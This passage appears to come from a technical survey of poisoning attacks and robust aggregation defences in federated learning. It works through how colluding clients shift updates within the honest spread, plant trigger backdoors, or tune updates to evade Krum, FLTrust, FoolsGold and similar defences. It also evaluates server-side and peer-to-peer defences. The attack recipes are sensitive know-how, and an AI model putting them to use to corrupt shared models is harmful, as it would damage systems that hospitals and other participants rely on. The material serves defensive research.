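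Krum's result of −0.78 comes from an honest client that has all 20 attackers as close neighbours. In a model with many parameters, Krum does worse and selects an attacker. Suppose $d$ parameters vary independently, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d$, because both are noisy. The squared distance is about $(1 + 0.84^2)d = 1.71d$ between an attacker and an honest client, and zero between two attackers. The attackers are therefore closer to every honest client than the honest clients are to one another.

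Krum scores each client by adding up its 28 smallest squared distances to other clients. The sum is about $15d$ for an attacker (19 zeros and nine distances to honest clients) and about $50d$ for an honest client. Krum would select even a lone attacker, whose score would be about $48d$ against $56d$ for an honest client. Baruch and colleagues also note that only one client needs to send the malicious parameters against Krum, although estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ takes a few.

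### What the attackers gain by agreeing

The coordinated attack is harder to filter out than gross outliers are, though it moves the median slightly less within one round. A crude cut-off at ±5 removes attackers at −1000 and restores the right answer, but it keeps those at −0.84. Twelve of the 30 honest clients lie farther from the mean than that.

The attackers have to push in the same direction, since ten at −0.84 and ten at +0.84 would leave both the average and the median at zero. They also gain by sending the same number, because most of the extra damage to the median comes from having 20 values at the same point. If they scattered around −0.84 as widely as honest clients scatter around 0, the average would still be −0.34, but the median would fall only to about −0.33. With half that scatter, the median would be about −0.47.

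The damage accumulates over rounds. An honest client's random noise changes direction from round to round, so its sum after $T$ rounds has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{T}$. The agreed shift keeps the same direction and adds up to $0.84T$. After 100 rounds, the shift totals 84, while the summed noise has a standard deviation of about 10.

The attackers measure their shift in standard deviations, so doubling the honest spread doubles the harm. With a standard deviation of 2, the shift is 1.68, the median is −1.68 and the average is −0.67. Non-IID data widen the spread through the offsets $b_i$. Baruch and colleagues designed the attack for a data centre that splits one dataset among its workers, which they consider harder to attack than clients with different distributions.

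### Half the accuracy on CIFAR-10

To test whether a shift of about one standard deviation hurts a real network, Baruch and colleagues first had every client shift every parameter, with no defence in place. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% at one standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.6% to 28.4% at half a standard deviation and to 20.9% at one. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to clients disagreeing more on the harder task, which leaves more room for a shift.

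In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 20% of the clients were corrupt and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. The reported 50% drop in accuracy is relative to the 59.6% reached without an attack.

| Rule | Relative loss | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then averages the values nearest the median in each parameter. Since the attackers get through the first stage, they can make up nearly half of the set that enters the second. Attackers controlling 5% of clients were enough to cause a 33% loss against Krum.

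Plain averaging performed best, as in the worked example, but an operator can't simply go back to it. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attackers could have one client send a huge vector in case the server averages, while the others keep sending small shifts.

Attackers can also hide a backdoor within the honest spread. They train a model to give their chosen label when an input contains a trigger, while keeping each parameter within a narrow band around the honest mean. With 24% of clients corrupt and a band of only 0.2 standard deviations, a bright square in the corner of an MNIST image produced the attackers' label almost every time under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 81% to 95% under these rules and 7% under plain averaging. With a wider band and more weight on the backdoor, however, plain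 averaging also reached 100% backdoor accuracy on MNIST.

The conference reviewers raised some fair objections. One asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside their own assumptions, since their proofs require honest updates to vary little. It partly is, but the experiments also show that ordinary training violates those assumptions, which the proofs could not establish. Another noted that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious clients had seen the honest updates. A third pointed to DRACO, a defence in which several workers compute the same gradients and which requires no assumption about the attack. DRACO suits a data centre, but clients in federated learning can't repeat each other's work without sharing data.

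### Reversed, optimised and copied updates

Inner-product manipulation tries to reverse the direction of training. A training step lowers the loss only if the aggregated gradient points broadly the same way as the true gradient, meaning that their inner product is positive. Attackers therefore send a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. Suppose the honest mean for one parameter is 0.2 and the standard deviation is again 1. Twenty attackers send −0.12, which is only a third of a standard deviation from the honest mean. Eleven of the 30 honest values lie below −0.12, so the attackers' values again fill the middle places and the median is −0.12, which has the wrong sign. The average of all 50 values is 0.07, so averaging would slow training but still move it the right way. The attack works best when gradients are small compared with how much they differ between clients.

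Fang and colleagues (2020) instead assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and searches for the updates that push the rule's output farthest against the direction in which honest training would have moved it. The attack works when the attacker is right about the rule. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found that with 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 52 percentage points for the trimmed mean and 35 for the median, but only 13 for Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's selections.

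Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack doesn't require knowing the aggregation rule. It makes the shift as large as possible while keeping the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the distances worked out for Krum, a shift of $z$ in every parameter puts an attacker at a squared distance of $(1+z^2)d$ from honest clients, whose squared distance from one another is $2d$, so $z$ can reach about 1. Non-IID data would allow a larger shift, since a single pair of unusual clients sets the limit.

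In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues used in their bucketing tests, every attacker copies the update of the same honest client, so that client counts several times over. This has little effect if the client is typical, but if its data are unusual, a model trained with a rule such as Krum may learn mainly from that client. The attack depends on non-IID data, because copying an honest client does no systematic harm when all clients draw from the same distribution. It also requires the attackers to see an honest update before sending their own. Inspecting updates one at a time cannot detect the attack, because each copy is identical to an honest update.

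In a distributed backdoor attack, the attackers split a trigger into pieces, such as four short bars that together form a pattern, and each trains its client's model to respond to one piece. At test time, they present the whole pattern. Each update carries a weaker trace of the backdoor than if one client had learned the full trigger, and the updates differ from one another because they encode different pieces.

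### Records of past rounds

A shift that the attackers agree on looks ordinary in one round but grows faster than noise over many, so a server that keeps a history of each client can look for it. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference in SafeguardSGD. The server keeps a running sum of each client's gradients over a shorter and a longer window. It picks a reference client whose sum is close to those of more than half of all clients, and expels any client whose sum is too far from the reference.

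In the worked example, the accumulated shift exceeds three standard deviations of accumulated noise after about 13 rounds. A smaller shift of 0.3, the size Allen-Zhu and colleagues used, takes about 100 rounds. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them malicious. Accuracy was 91.7% without attackers. Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, accuracy stayed at about 92% with SafeguardSGD but fell to between 21% and 22% with Krum and both medians. Attackers who knew the defence sent the honest gradient reversed and scaled by 0.6, which kept them below the thresholds. SafeguardSGD caught none of them, but accuracy fell only to 89%.

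The historical result therefore no longer holds against every defence, though SafeguardSGD works only under certain conditions. The operator must first run the task on an honest worker to set the thresholds. The defence also relies on attackers mostly keeping the same identities, though Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that it still works if the server periodically readmits all expelled clients. An open network in which expelled clients return under new names would be harder to defend. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider another evasion, in which each malicious client decides every round whether to attack or behave honestly, and so earns trust between attacks.

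Differences between clients' data are the more serious obstacle in federated learning. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that every honest worker's gradient is correct on average, so that only noise accumulates. But a client with an offset $b_i$ of −0.84 accumulates −84 after 100 rounds, just as an attacker does, so the specialist hospital would be among the first clients removed.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes a defence that instead compares each client with its own past. It first describes an attack in which malicious clients send their updates to an orchestrating server that knows the defence in use. This server simulates that defence on many candidate updates and selects those most likely to pass as honest and to get honest clients flagged. Some malicious clients flip labels, while others distort their gradients by as much as three or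 four standard deviations per parameter. The attack relies more on testing updates against the defence than on keeping the distortions small.

Shaaban and colleagues tested the attack on moderately unequal data against Krum, the trimmed mean and MUD-HoG, a detector that already uses each client's gradient history. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10% (chance level) on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean resisted better at first but degraded sharply at 15% malicious clients, and above 30% none of these defences detected the attack.

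Their own detector predicts each client's next gradient from its previous gradient and the model's movement since then, using the client's past updates to estimate how its gradient responds to such movement. It treats clients as suspect if their updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. Together with a procedure for repairing the damaged model, it reportedly restored MNIST accuracy from about 9% to 90%. A specialist with a steady offset should pass because its previous gradient contains the same offset, but a constant malicious shift would cancel out of the comparison for the same reason. SafeguardSGD would catch that shift but would also expel the specialist.

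### Similarity as a sign of collusion

ProDiGy is one of several defences that treat similarity as suspicious. Another, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose contributions resemble one another. In *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023) observe that this assumption is almost the opposite of the one behind rules like Krum. Naively combining the two would discard both the honest clients most similar to the others and those least similar. Zhang and colleagues warn that clustering defences can instead accept malicious updates, when well-crafted ones form a dense group that the server mistakes for the honest one.

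Wan and colleagues try to reconcile the two with a fixed threshold. The server rejects any two updates whose cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) exceeds 0.8, and only then looks for outliers among the rest. They argue that honest updates are never that alike, even with IID data. That depends on the noise. If honest updates share an average $g$ and each of $d$ parameters has variance $\sigma^2$, their cosine similarity is about

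$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + d\sigma^2},$$

which passes 0.8 once $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is more than four times $d\sigma^2$. Clients with large, similar datasets could get there early in training, when gradients are large. The rule also gives a mimic attacker a new weapon, because a copy of the specialist hospital's update would get both the copy and the specialist rejected.

Such tests still have some value because they force attackers to scatter. In the worked example, full scatter reduced the damage to the median from 0.84 to 0.33. But scattered attackers can still push in the same direction, and they may not need to communicate to do it.

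In Mouri and colleagues' XFED attack, compromised clients exchange no information with each other. Each one trains honestly, then pushes its update in a harmful direction by a distance it infers from how far the shared model has been moving between rounds. They all follow the same rule because the same malware infected them. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The XFED results are for the stronger of its two versions.

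| Defence | XFED | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 26.1 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.2 | 38.6 | 16.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.9 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| FoolsGold | 53.6 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| FLAME (clustering) | 67.5 | 62.2 | 28.4 |
| FLTrust (trusted data) | 8.8 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

FoolsGold kept losses to about 11 points against the two attacks whose clients coordinate their updates, but lost 54 to XFED, whose clients act alone. The likely reason is that this version of XFED multiplies each attacker's honest vector by a single number, which preserves the angle between two attackers' vectors if both multipliers have the same sign. A server comparing those vectors by angle would therefore find the attackers no more alike than honest clients. If it first subtracted the previous global model, the attackers would share a component, because each has shrunk the same starting point.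 FoolsGold's results also varied widely. It lost 36 points to XFED on MNIST but under 5 in one Fashion-MNIST test, and it did worst when attackers were few or very numerous.

These results come mostly from IID data, where clients' honest updates resemble one another, so attackers who each reverse their own update push the model in a similar direction without communicating. On non-IID data, each attacker would reverse a somewhat different update. Mouri and colleagues did find that XFED's effect shrank on a shopping dataset as the split became more uneven, though accuracy without attackers also fell.

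High similarity can therefore reveal attackers who send near-copies, but low similarity is no evidence of honesty. Nor can a server use similarity to distinguish accomplices from hospitals with similar patients. FLTrust, the only defence in the table that kept every loss below ten points, checks each update against a gradient that the server computes on data it trusts, instead of comparing clients with one another.

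## Judging updates against a model trained on trusted data

Robust aggregation rules are limited because the server sees only what clients send. A server or another client can gain evidence of its own by training a reference model on data it trusts and comparing each update with that model.

Defences of this kind don't need an honest majority, because they compare each update with the reference separately, and the number of attackers doesn't change the result. The median, by contrast, moves as more attackers join. This helps even when attackers are a clear minority of all clients, because servers usually sample a few clients per round, and attackers can be the majority of a sample. In the setting considered in *ToFi* (Xia, Tao and Li), with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ten selected each round, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 0.4% of rounds.

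### Checking whether an update lowers the loss

Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, designed for distributed training in general, tries out each update on a few trusted examples. If a client sends the gradient $u$, the server computes

$$\text{score}(u) = L_0(w) - L_0(w - \eta u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2 ,$$

where $L_0$ is the average loss on the trusted examples. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers that loss, and the last is a small penalty on long updates, which do more harm if they turn out to be bad. The server discards the $\hat{f}$ lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws the examples only after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to them.

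As long as $\hat{f}$ is at least the true number of attackers $f$, the server keeps no more updates than there are honest clients, so every update it keeps scores at least as well as some honest one. The server may still keep an attacker's update, but only if it looks useful on the trusted examples. This argument requires only one honest client. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, using just four images to score updates. They report that it converged better than the median and Krum when most workers were faulty.

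In the earlier hospital example, suppose the server's patients all have the common symptom, and the loss on them is $(1-a)^2$. The ordinary hospitals that sent 0.6 and 1.4 get the two lowest scores, so Zeno discards their updates and keeps those of both attackers, who sent 0.7. But it also keeps the specialist's update, because a change to $b$ does not raise the loss on patients without the rare symptom. The result is 0.925 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$, which is 0.08 from the honest average, compared with 0.28 for the filter that discarded the most distant updates. For the same reason, Zeno would keep an invented rule about the rare symptom, unless some of the server's own patients had it.

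Zeno still needs an estimate of $f$, and a cautious estimate is expensive. With IID data, the error that remains after long training is proportional to

$$\frac{(\hat{f} - f + 1)(n - f)}{(n - \hat{f})^2} .$$

With 20 clients, 12 of them faulty, this is 0.125 if the operator discards exactly 12 updates and 2.5 if it discards 16. Xie and colleagues also prove convergence for unequal data, with a remaining error of order $\hat{f}/n$, but for this proof they assume that the server holds the entire training set, which a server in federated learning never does. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) extended the idea to anonymous clients that send updates at any time, and dropped the upper bound on the number of attackers.

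### Checking whether an update points the same way

FLTrust compares directions. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the service provider collect a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. In each round the server trains on it as a client would and obtains its own update $x_0$. Each client's update $x_i$ gets a trust score equal to its cosine similarity with $x_0$, or zero if that is negative:

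$$s_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle x_i, x_0 \rangle}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_0 \rVert}\right).$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by the scores:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i} \sum_{i=1}^n s_i \, \frac{\lVert x_0 \rVert}{\lVert x_i \rVert} \, x_i .$$

Rescaling stops an attacker from dominating the average with a huge vector. Setting negative scores to zero ensures that every update in the average has a positive component along $x_0$, so the average does too. Unlike Zeno, FLTrust needs no estimate of $f$.

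FLTrust, using fewer than 100 root examples, had a 4% error rate under every attack Cao and colleagues tried on an IID version of MNIST, the same as plain averaging without attackers. An attack tuned to Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%. FLTrust's error stayed at 4% when 60% of the clients colluded in an attack optimised against FLTrust.

In the hospital example, rescaling cancels the attack completely, because the attackers only made their change to $a$ too small and rescaling restores its length. But rescaling also shrinks the specialist's unusually long update, and FLTrust then gives that update less weight because its direction differs from that of the server's update. Even if the server's own update equals the honest average, FLTrust returns 0.99 for $a$ and 0.06 for $b$, about a quarter of the correct change to $b$.

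The main weakness of cosine similarity is that an update can score high and still have a large component perpendicular to the reference direction $x_0$. At a cosine of 0.71, this component is as large as the one along $x_0$. Attackers can use it for any purpose, including a backdoor, of which clean root data contain no evidence. Suppose 40% of clients send such updates, while the honest clients score only 0.3 because their data differ. The attackers then hold 61% of the total weight and push the model perpendicular to $x_0$ by 0.43 times the length of $x_0$ in every round. Raising the acceptance threshold would remove the honest clients first.

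### Where the server's clean data come from

To get trusted data, a keyboard maker could pay people to type a few hundred sentences. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) suggests labelling a public dataset by hand. Getting enough examples is seldom the obstacle, since *ToFi* puts the number needed at 100 to 500. But the examples must also resemble the clients' combined data, which the server can't inspect. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well as long as the trusted data do not diverge too much from the overall distribution. The operator can't measure that divergence directly, and a small sample is most likely to miss rare cases.

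*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data* (Zhai, Ren and colleagues, 2021) instead has every client give the server some of its private examples. The server tests each update on examples from the client that sent it, so it would judge the specialist hospital on patients with the rare symptom. It combines the result with an anomaly detector's score and drops every client whose combined score is below average. Clients therefore lose some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Attackers also get to choose their own test examples, so a client that flips labels can hand over examples with flipped labels and do well on them. Some score is nearly always below average, so the server drops honest clients even when nobody is attacking.

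Scoring each update also conflicts with privacy, because an individual update can reveal private data. Many systems therefore use cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues resolve this conflict by having clients compute an FLTrust-like score on encrypted shares of the updates. However, the server has to correct false shares, so their guarantee requires more than half the clients to be honest, a condition that trusted data otherwise makes unnecessary.

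### Testing what a model does

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) judges client models by their predictions, not their parameters. It relies on models usually being more confident about examples they have trained on. The server sends every client a tiny clean dataset, and each client must include many copies of it in its training data. An honest client's model should then be confident about these examples, while tampering tends to reduce that confidence.

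Before training starts, the server builds 100 practice models on the same examples. Some imitate honest clients and others imitate known attacks, and one honest practice model serves as the reference. The server compares each of the others with the reference by computing the mean squared difference in all predicted probabilities and the mean absolute difference in the probability of the correct class. It then trains a classifier to separate honest models from malicious ones using these two numbers. During federated learning, the server applies the classifier to every client's model and averages only those it classifies as honest.

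Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with 30 clients, 27 of them malicious, on an extremely uneven Dirichlet split ($\beta = 0.01$). The attackers used seven different attacks at once.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attackers | 97.3 | 85.9 | 99.2 |
| FedGuard | 92.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Loss test on trusted data | 9.6 | 9.8 | 86.7 |
| FLTrust | 27.4 | 46.6 | 0.3 |
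| Median | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.3 |

In a smaller run with seven attackers and one honest client, FLTrust accepted updates with small random noise in all ten rounds, while FedGuard accepted no malicious model. FLTrust also accepted every update from an attacker who multiplied parameters by 0.5. If that amounts to halving the update, accepting it does no harm because FLTrust rescales the update's length.

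These results are less decisive than they look. The trusted dataset, which FLTrust also used, was 0.01% of the data. For MNIST that is seven images, too few to include all ten digits. The median could not have reached 64% if the 27 attackers had been coordinated, so the seven attacks probably interfered with one another. FedGuard's 93% accuracy on test images is also hard to reconcile with the split. At $\beta = 0.01$, nearly all images of a digit go to one client, so three honest clients would together hold images of about one of the ten digits.

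The classifier had also been trained on known attacks. A more capable attacker would train on the tiny dataset as instructed and add a backdoor, and its model could then be as confident about the seven images as an honest client's.

### Clients that judge their neighbours

In peer-to-peer learning, each client can trust its own data, so nobody has to collect a root dataset. But a client may have little data, and it may be quite different from its neighbours' data.

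In UBAR, a client first keeps the neighbours' models closest to its own, then averages those that have a lower loss than its own model on its local data. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first step as keeping as many neighbours as there are honest ones, a number the client would have to know. The loss test works poorly on non-IID data, because an honest neighbour trained on other classes will usually do worse than the client's own model on the client's examples.

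Self-centred clipping rejects nobody. A client moves towards each neighbour's model, but only up to a radius $\tau$:

$$w^i \leftarrow w^i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} T_{ij}\,(w^j - w^i)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert w^j - w^i \rVert}\right).$$

An attacker can therefore pull the client by at most $T_{ij}\tau$ per round, but the same limit applies to an honest neighbour with unusual data. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule this way. Fang and colleagues instead describe it as limiting the length of the received model to the length of the client's own. That rule would be much weaker, because a model with every sign reversed has the same length and would pass unchanged. If they tested that version, their poor results for self-centred clipping are weak evidence about the rule above.

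BALANCE, which Fang and colleagues propose themselves, accepts or rejects whole models. After its local training in round $t$ of $T$, client $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model only if

$$\lVert w^i - w^j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\nu t/T}\, \lVert w^i \rVert .$$

It then keeps a share $\alpha$ of its own model and takes the rest from the average of the accepted ones:

$$w^i \leftarrow \alpha w^i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|A_i|} \sum_{j \in A_i} w^j ,$$

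where $A_i$ is the set of accepted neighbours. The radius shrinks over the rounds because honest models should grow closer as training converges. With the default settings ($\gamma = 0.3$, $\nu = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$), it falls from 30% of the length of the client's model to 11%. The client needs to know neither how many neighbours are malicious nor how the network is connected.

### What the BALANCE theorem guarantees

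Fang and colleagues prove that every honest client ends up near the best model if the loss is strongly convex, and near a point with zero gradient if it is not convex. They assume a smooth loss, bounded models and gradients, and a network in which the honest clients stay connected after the removal of all attackers. They also assume that each honest client's gradients are on average the gradients of the overall loss, which amounts to assuming IID data. In the convex case, the expected excess loss after $T$ rounds is at most

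$$(1-\mu\eta)^T \Delta_0 + \frac{2L\eta\sigma^2}{\mu} + \frac{2\gamma(1-\alpha)AW}{\mu\eta} .$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the client's excess loss at the start, $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, $\sigma^2$ is the gradient noise, $A$ is the largest gradient norm, and $W$ is the largest norm of the model's parameter vector.

The last term covers what attackers can do, and it doesn't shrink with more rounds. Strong convexity alone already keeps the excess loss below $A^2/2\mu$ for any model the client could hold, so the theorem adds information only when

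$$4\gamma(1-\alpha)W < \eta A .$$

Accepted neighbours can pull a client at most $\gamma(1-\alpha)W$ in one round, and the client's own training step can move it at most $\eta A$. The guarantee is therefore useful only if $\gamma(1-\alpha)W$ is less than a quarter of $\eta A$. With the settings Fang and colleagues used for linear regression, meeting this condition would require a gradient 1,000 times as long as the model.

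The term disappears at $\alpha = 1$, when a client ignores its neighbours. Under the IID assumption, a client's own gradients already lead to the common optimum. The theorem therefore bounds the harm collaboration can do but does not prove that collaboration helps.

### How BALANCE performed

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem, and they use data that differs between clients. In the main MNIST test, 20 clients each had ten neighbours, four were malicious, and about 80% of each client's images showed the same digit. The table gives the error rate of the honest client with the highest error. The last column is for a test in which each client held images of only three digits.

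| Error (%) | No attack | Corrupted inputs | Attack tuned to the trimmed mean | Attack tuned to BALANCE | No attack, three digits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 10 |
| Median | 14 | 45 | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| UBAR | 14 | 90 | 14 | 14 | 42 |
| Self-centred clipping | 10 | 10 | 91 | 91 | 10 |
| BALANCE | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

UBAR's error of 42% without any attacker is consistent with the objection to its loss test. BALANCE's error did not exceed 14% under any attack in the three-digit setting, and backdoor accuracy against it was about 1% in the main test. Fang and colleagues report that it withstood their tuned attack even when 80% of clients were malicious. The shrinking radius contributed little, since errors in the main test were 10% to 11% with it and 10% to 14% with a fixed radius.

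They also adapted FLTrust to this setting, and backdoor accuracy against it reached 73% on MNIST and 99% on Fashion-MNIST. Their version measures the cosine similarity between whole models instead of updates. This makes the test easier to pass, because models that share a starting point and are mixed every round are already similar.

The same similarity helps explain why a radius of 30% didn't exclude honest clients with different digits. Mixing keeps honest models close together, so the distance test depends on clients having already accepted one another's models.

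### Screening before downloading

All these peer-to-peer tests require a client to download a model before rejecting it. Rangwala and colleagues calculate that a client with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters would receive 72 gigabytes per round. In their method, SketchGuard, clients first compare short summaries of the models, called sketches. To make one, a client assigns each parameter at random to one of a few buckets, gives it a random sign and adds up the values in each bucket. The distance between two sketches approximates the distance between the models, so a client can apply BALANCE's radius to the sketches and download only the models that pass.

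Sketches lose information, and an attacker can exploit that loss. If two parameters share a bucket and have the same sign, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other changes the model but not the sketch. SketchGuard therefore has clients commit to their models before anyone knows the random assignment for that round. It also applies the exact distance test to every model it downloads and bans any sender whose model doesn't match its sketch.

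Under attack, SketchGuard sent 70% as much data as a full exchange and took 61% as long per round as BALANCE on simulated mixed-speed links. Its error stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the uncompressed filter's. The savings come from not downloading models that fail screening, so they should vanish when all neighbours pass. SketchGuard's guarantees apply only when attackers are fewer than half of each client's neighbours. The method does not change how the reference and radius are chosen.

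### References that absorb other clients' updates

In BALANCE, a client's reference is its current model, which incorporates the models it accepted from neighbours in earlier rounds. If the client accepts a malicious model, the reference moves towards the attackers' models, and the region of acceptable models moves with it.

Suppose all honest clients hold the same model, with one parameter whose correct value is 0. In each round, local training removes 1% of the parameter's error. Clients accept any model whose value is within 0.1 of their own, and a fifth of the accepted models come from attackers, who always send a value 0.1 above the clients' own. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the attackers add $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ to the parameter per round. The parameter rises to about 1.0, where local training removes as much as the attackers add. The error is then ten times the acceptance radius,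 even though every malicious model passed the test.

Fang and colleagues' experiments show no drift this large, and a shrinking radius would reduce it. But their theorem doesn't rule out such drift, because its last term compares the same two quantities, the neighbours' pull and the client's own step.

A client can avoid the drift by keeping a second model that it trains only on its own data and never mixes with other clients' models. In the example, that model would stay at 0, and the client would reject anything above 0.1. Neighbours cannot poison this second model, though it is only as clean as the client's own data.

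A model trained only on a client's own data is less accurate. When clients in the MNIST experiment trained alone, the worst-off one had an error of 29%, compared with 10% for BALANCE. A client can use the mixed model for predictions and the local one only for judging updates, as SureFED does, but a less accurate model is still a worse reference. Separately trained models also converge to different parameters when their data differ, so the distance to honest neighbours may not shrink over time. An acceptance radius that shrinks on a schedule would then eventually exclude them.

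### Why no single distance threshold works

Suppose an ordinary hospital has trained a local model on its own patients, thousands with the common symptom and none with the rare one. The model's parameters are $a = 2.0$ and $b = 0$. An honest specialist sends $a = 2.0$ and $b = 2.0$. An attacker sends $a = 1.6$ and $b = 0$, which weakens the response to the common symptom by a fifth.

The specialist's model is 2.0 away from the hospital's, and the attacker's is 0.4 away. With BALANCE's default settings, the radius starts at 0.6, so the hospital rejects the specialist and accepts the attacker. By the end of training the radius is 0.22, which excludes this attacker but not one who sends $a = 1.8$. To accept the specialist, the hospital would need a radius of at least 2.0, which would also let an attacker send $a = 0$ and remove the response to the common symptom altogether.

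A single radius applies the same limit to $a$ and $b$, although the hospital knows a great deal about $a$ and almost nothing about $b$. Suppose the hospital also records its uncertainty as a standard deviation, 0.05 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$. The attacker's 1.6 for $a$ is then eight standard deviations from the hospital's own value, and even 1.8 is four away. The specialist's value for $b$ is only 1.3 standard deviations away. A limit of three standard deviations per parameter therefore rejects both attackers and accepts the specialist. SureFED's bounded-confidence test is based on this idea. However, an attacker who invented a value of 2.0 for $b$ would also pass, because the hospital has no patient records to check it against.

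## What Bayesian uncertainty adds to federated averaging

Bayesian inference can compute standard deviations like the hospital's, which are 0.05 for $a$ (the common symptom) and 1.5 for $b$ (the rare one). Federated averaging can use them to weight each client's estimate. This helps honest clients whose data differ but gives no protection against clients that lie.

### From prior to posterior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values a parameter $w$ could plausibly have before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed data $D$ if $w$ were the true value. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over $w$ after seeing the data:

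$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)} .$$

Suppose the hospital's prior for each parameter is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Each patient with a symptom provides one measurement of the matching parameter, with a noise standard deviation of 3. For normal distributions, precisions (one divided by the variance) add. Each patient adds 1/9, so 3,600 patients with the common symptom raise the precision of $a$ from 0.44 to about 400, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05. The hospital has no patients with the rare symptom, so its posterior for $b$ is the same as its prior.

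The wide tolerance for $b$ therefore comes from the choice of prior, not from data. If the prior standard deviation were 0.5, the specialist's value of 2.0 would be four standard deviations from the prior mean, and the hospital would reject it under a limit of three.

### A neural network with uncertain parameters

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of parameters and averages the resulting outputs. Computing the exact posterior is intractable because its normalizing constant, $p(D)$, is an integral over all possible parameter values. Variational inference instead picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member $q$ closest to the posterior.

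The search minimises a loss called the variational free energy, which Heydaribeni and colleagues use in SureFED:

$$F(q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] .$$

The second term measures how badly the network fits the data, averaged over parameters drawn from $q$. For a classifier this is the usual cross-entropy loss. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(w)/p(w)$ under $q$. It is zero when $q$ equals the prior and grows as $q$ moves away from it or becomes much narrower. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

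$$F(q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) - \log p(D) .$$

Since $\log p(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, minimising the free energy brings $q$ as close to the true posterior as the chosen family allows.

The hospital's calculation shows how the two terms balance. If the prior has variance $s^2$ and each of $m$ patients adds noise of variance $v$, the part of $F$ that depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of $q$ is

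$$-\ln \sigma + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{m}{v}\right).$$

The logarithm keeps $\sigma$ from shrinking to zero, and the other part keeps it from growing. The minimum is at $1/\sigma^2 = 1/s^2 + m/v$, the same sum of precisions as before.

### What a diagonal Gaussian leaves out

SureFED, like most of the methods in this section, uses a diagonal Gaussian for $q$. Each parameter has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent of the others. Clients therefore train and send two numbers per parameter instead of one. Heydaribeni and colleagues compute $\sigma$ as $\log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is positive for any value of $\rho$ learned in training.

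This diagonal Gaussian approximation ignores correlations between parameters. Suppose two parameters each have a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data show only that their sum is 0, to within 0.1. In the exact posterior, each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.71, because one can rise as long as the other falls. The diagonal Gaussian with the lowest free energy gives each a standard deviation of 0.10, because larger independent variations would move the sum too far from 0. A neighbour's model with parameters 0.5 and −0.5 makes the same predictions as one with 0 and 0, but differs from it by five of the approximation's standard deviations in each parameter.

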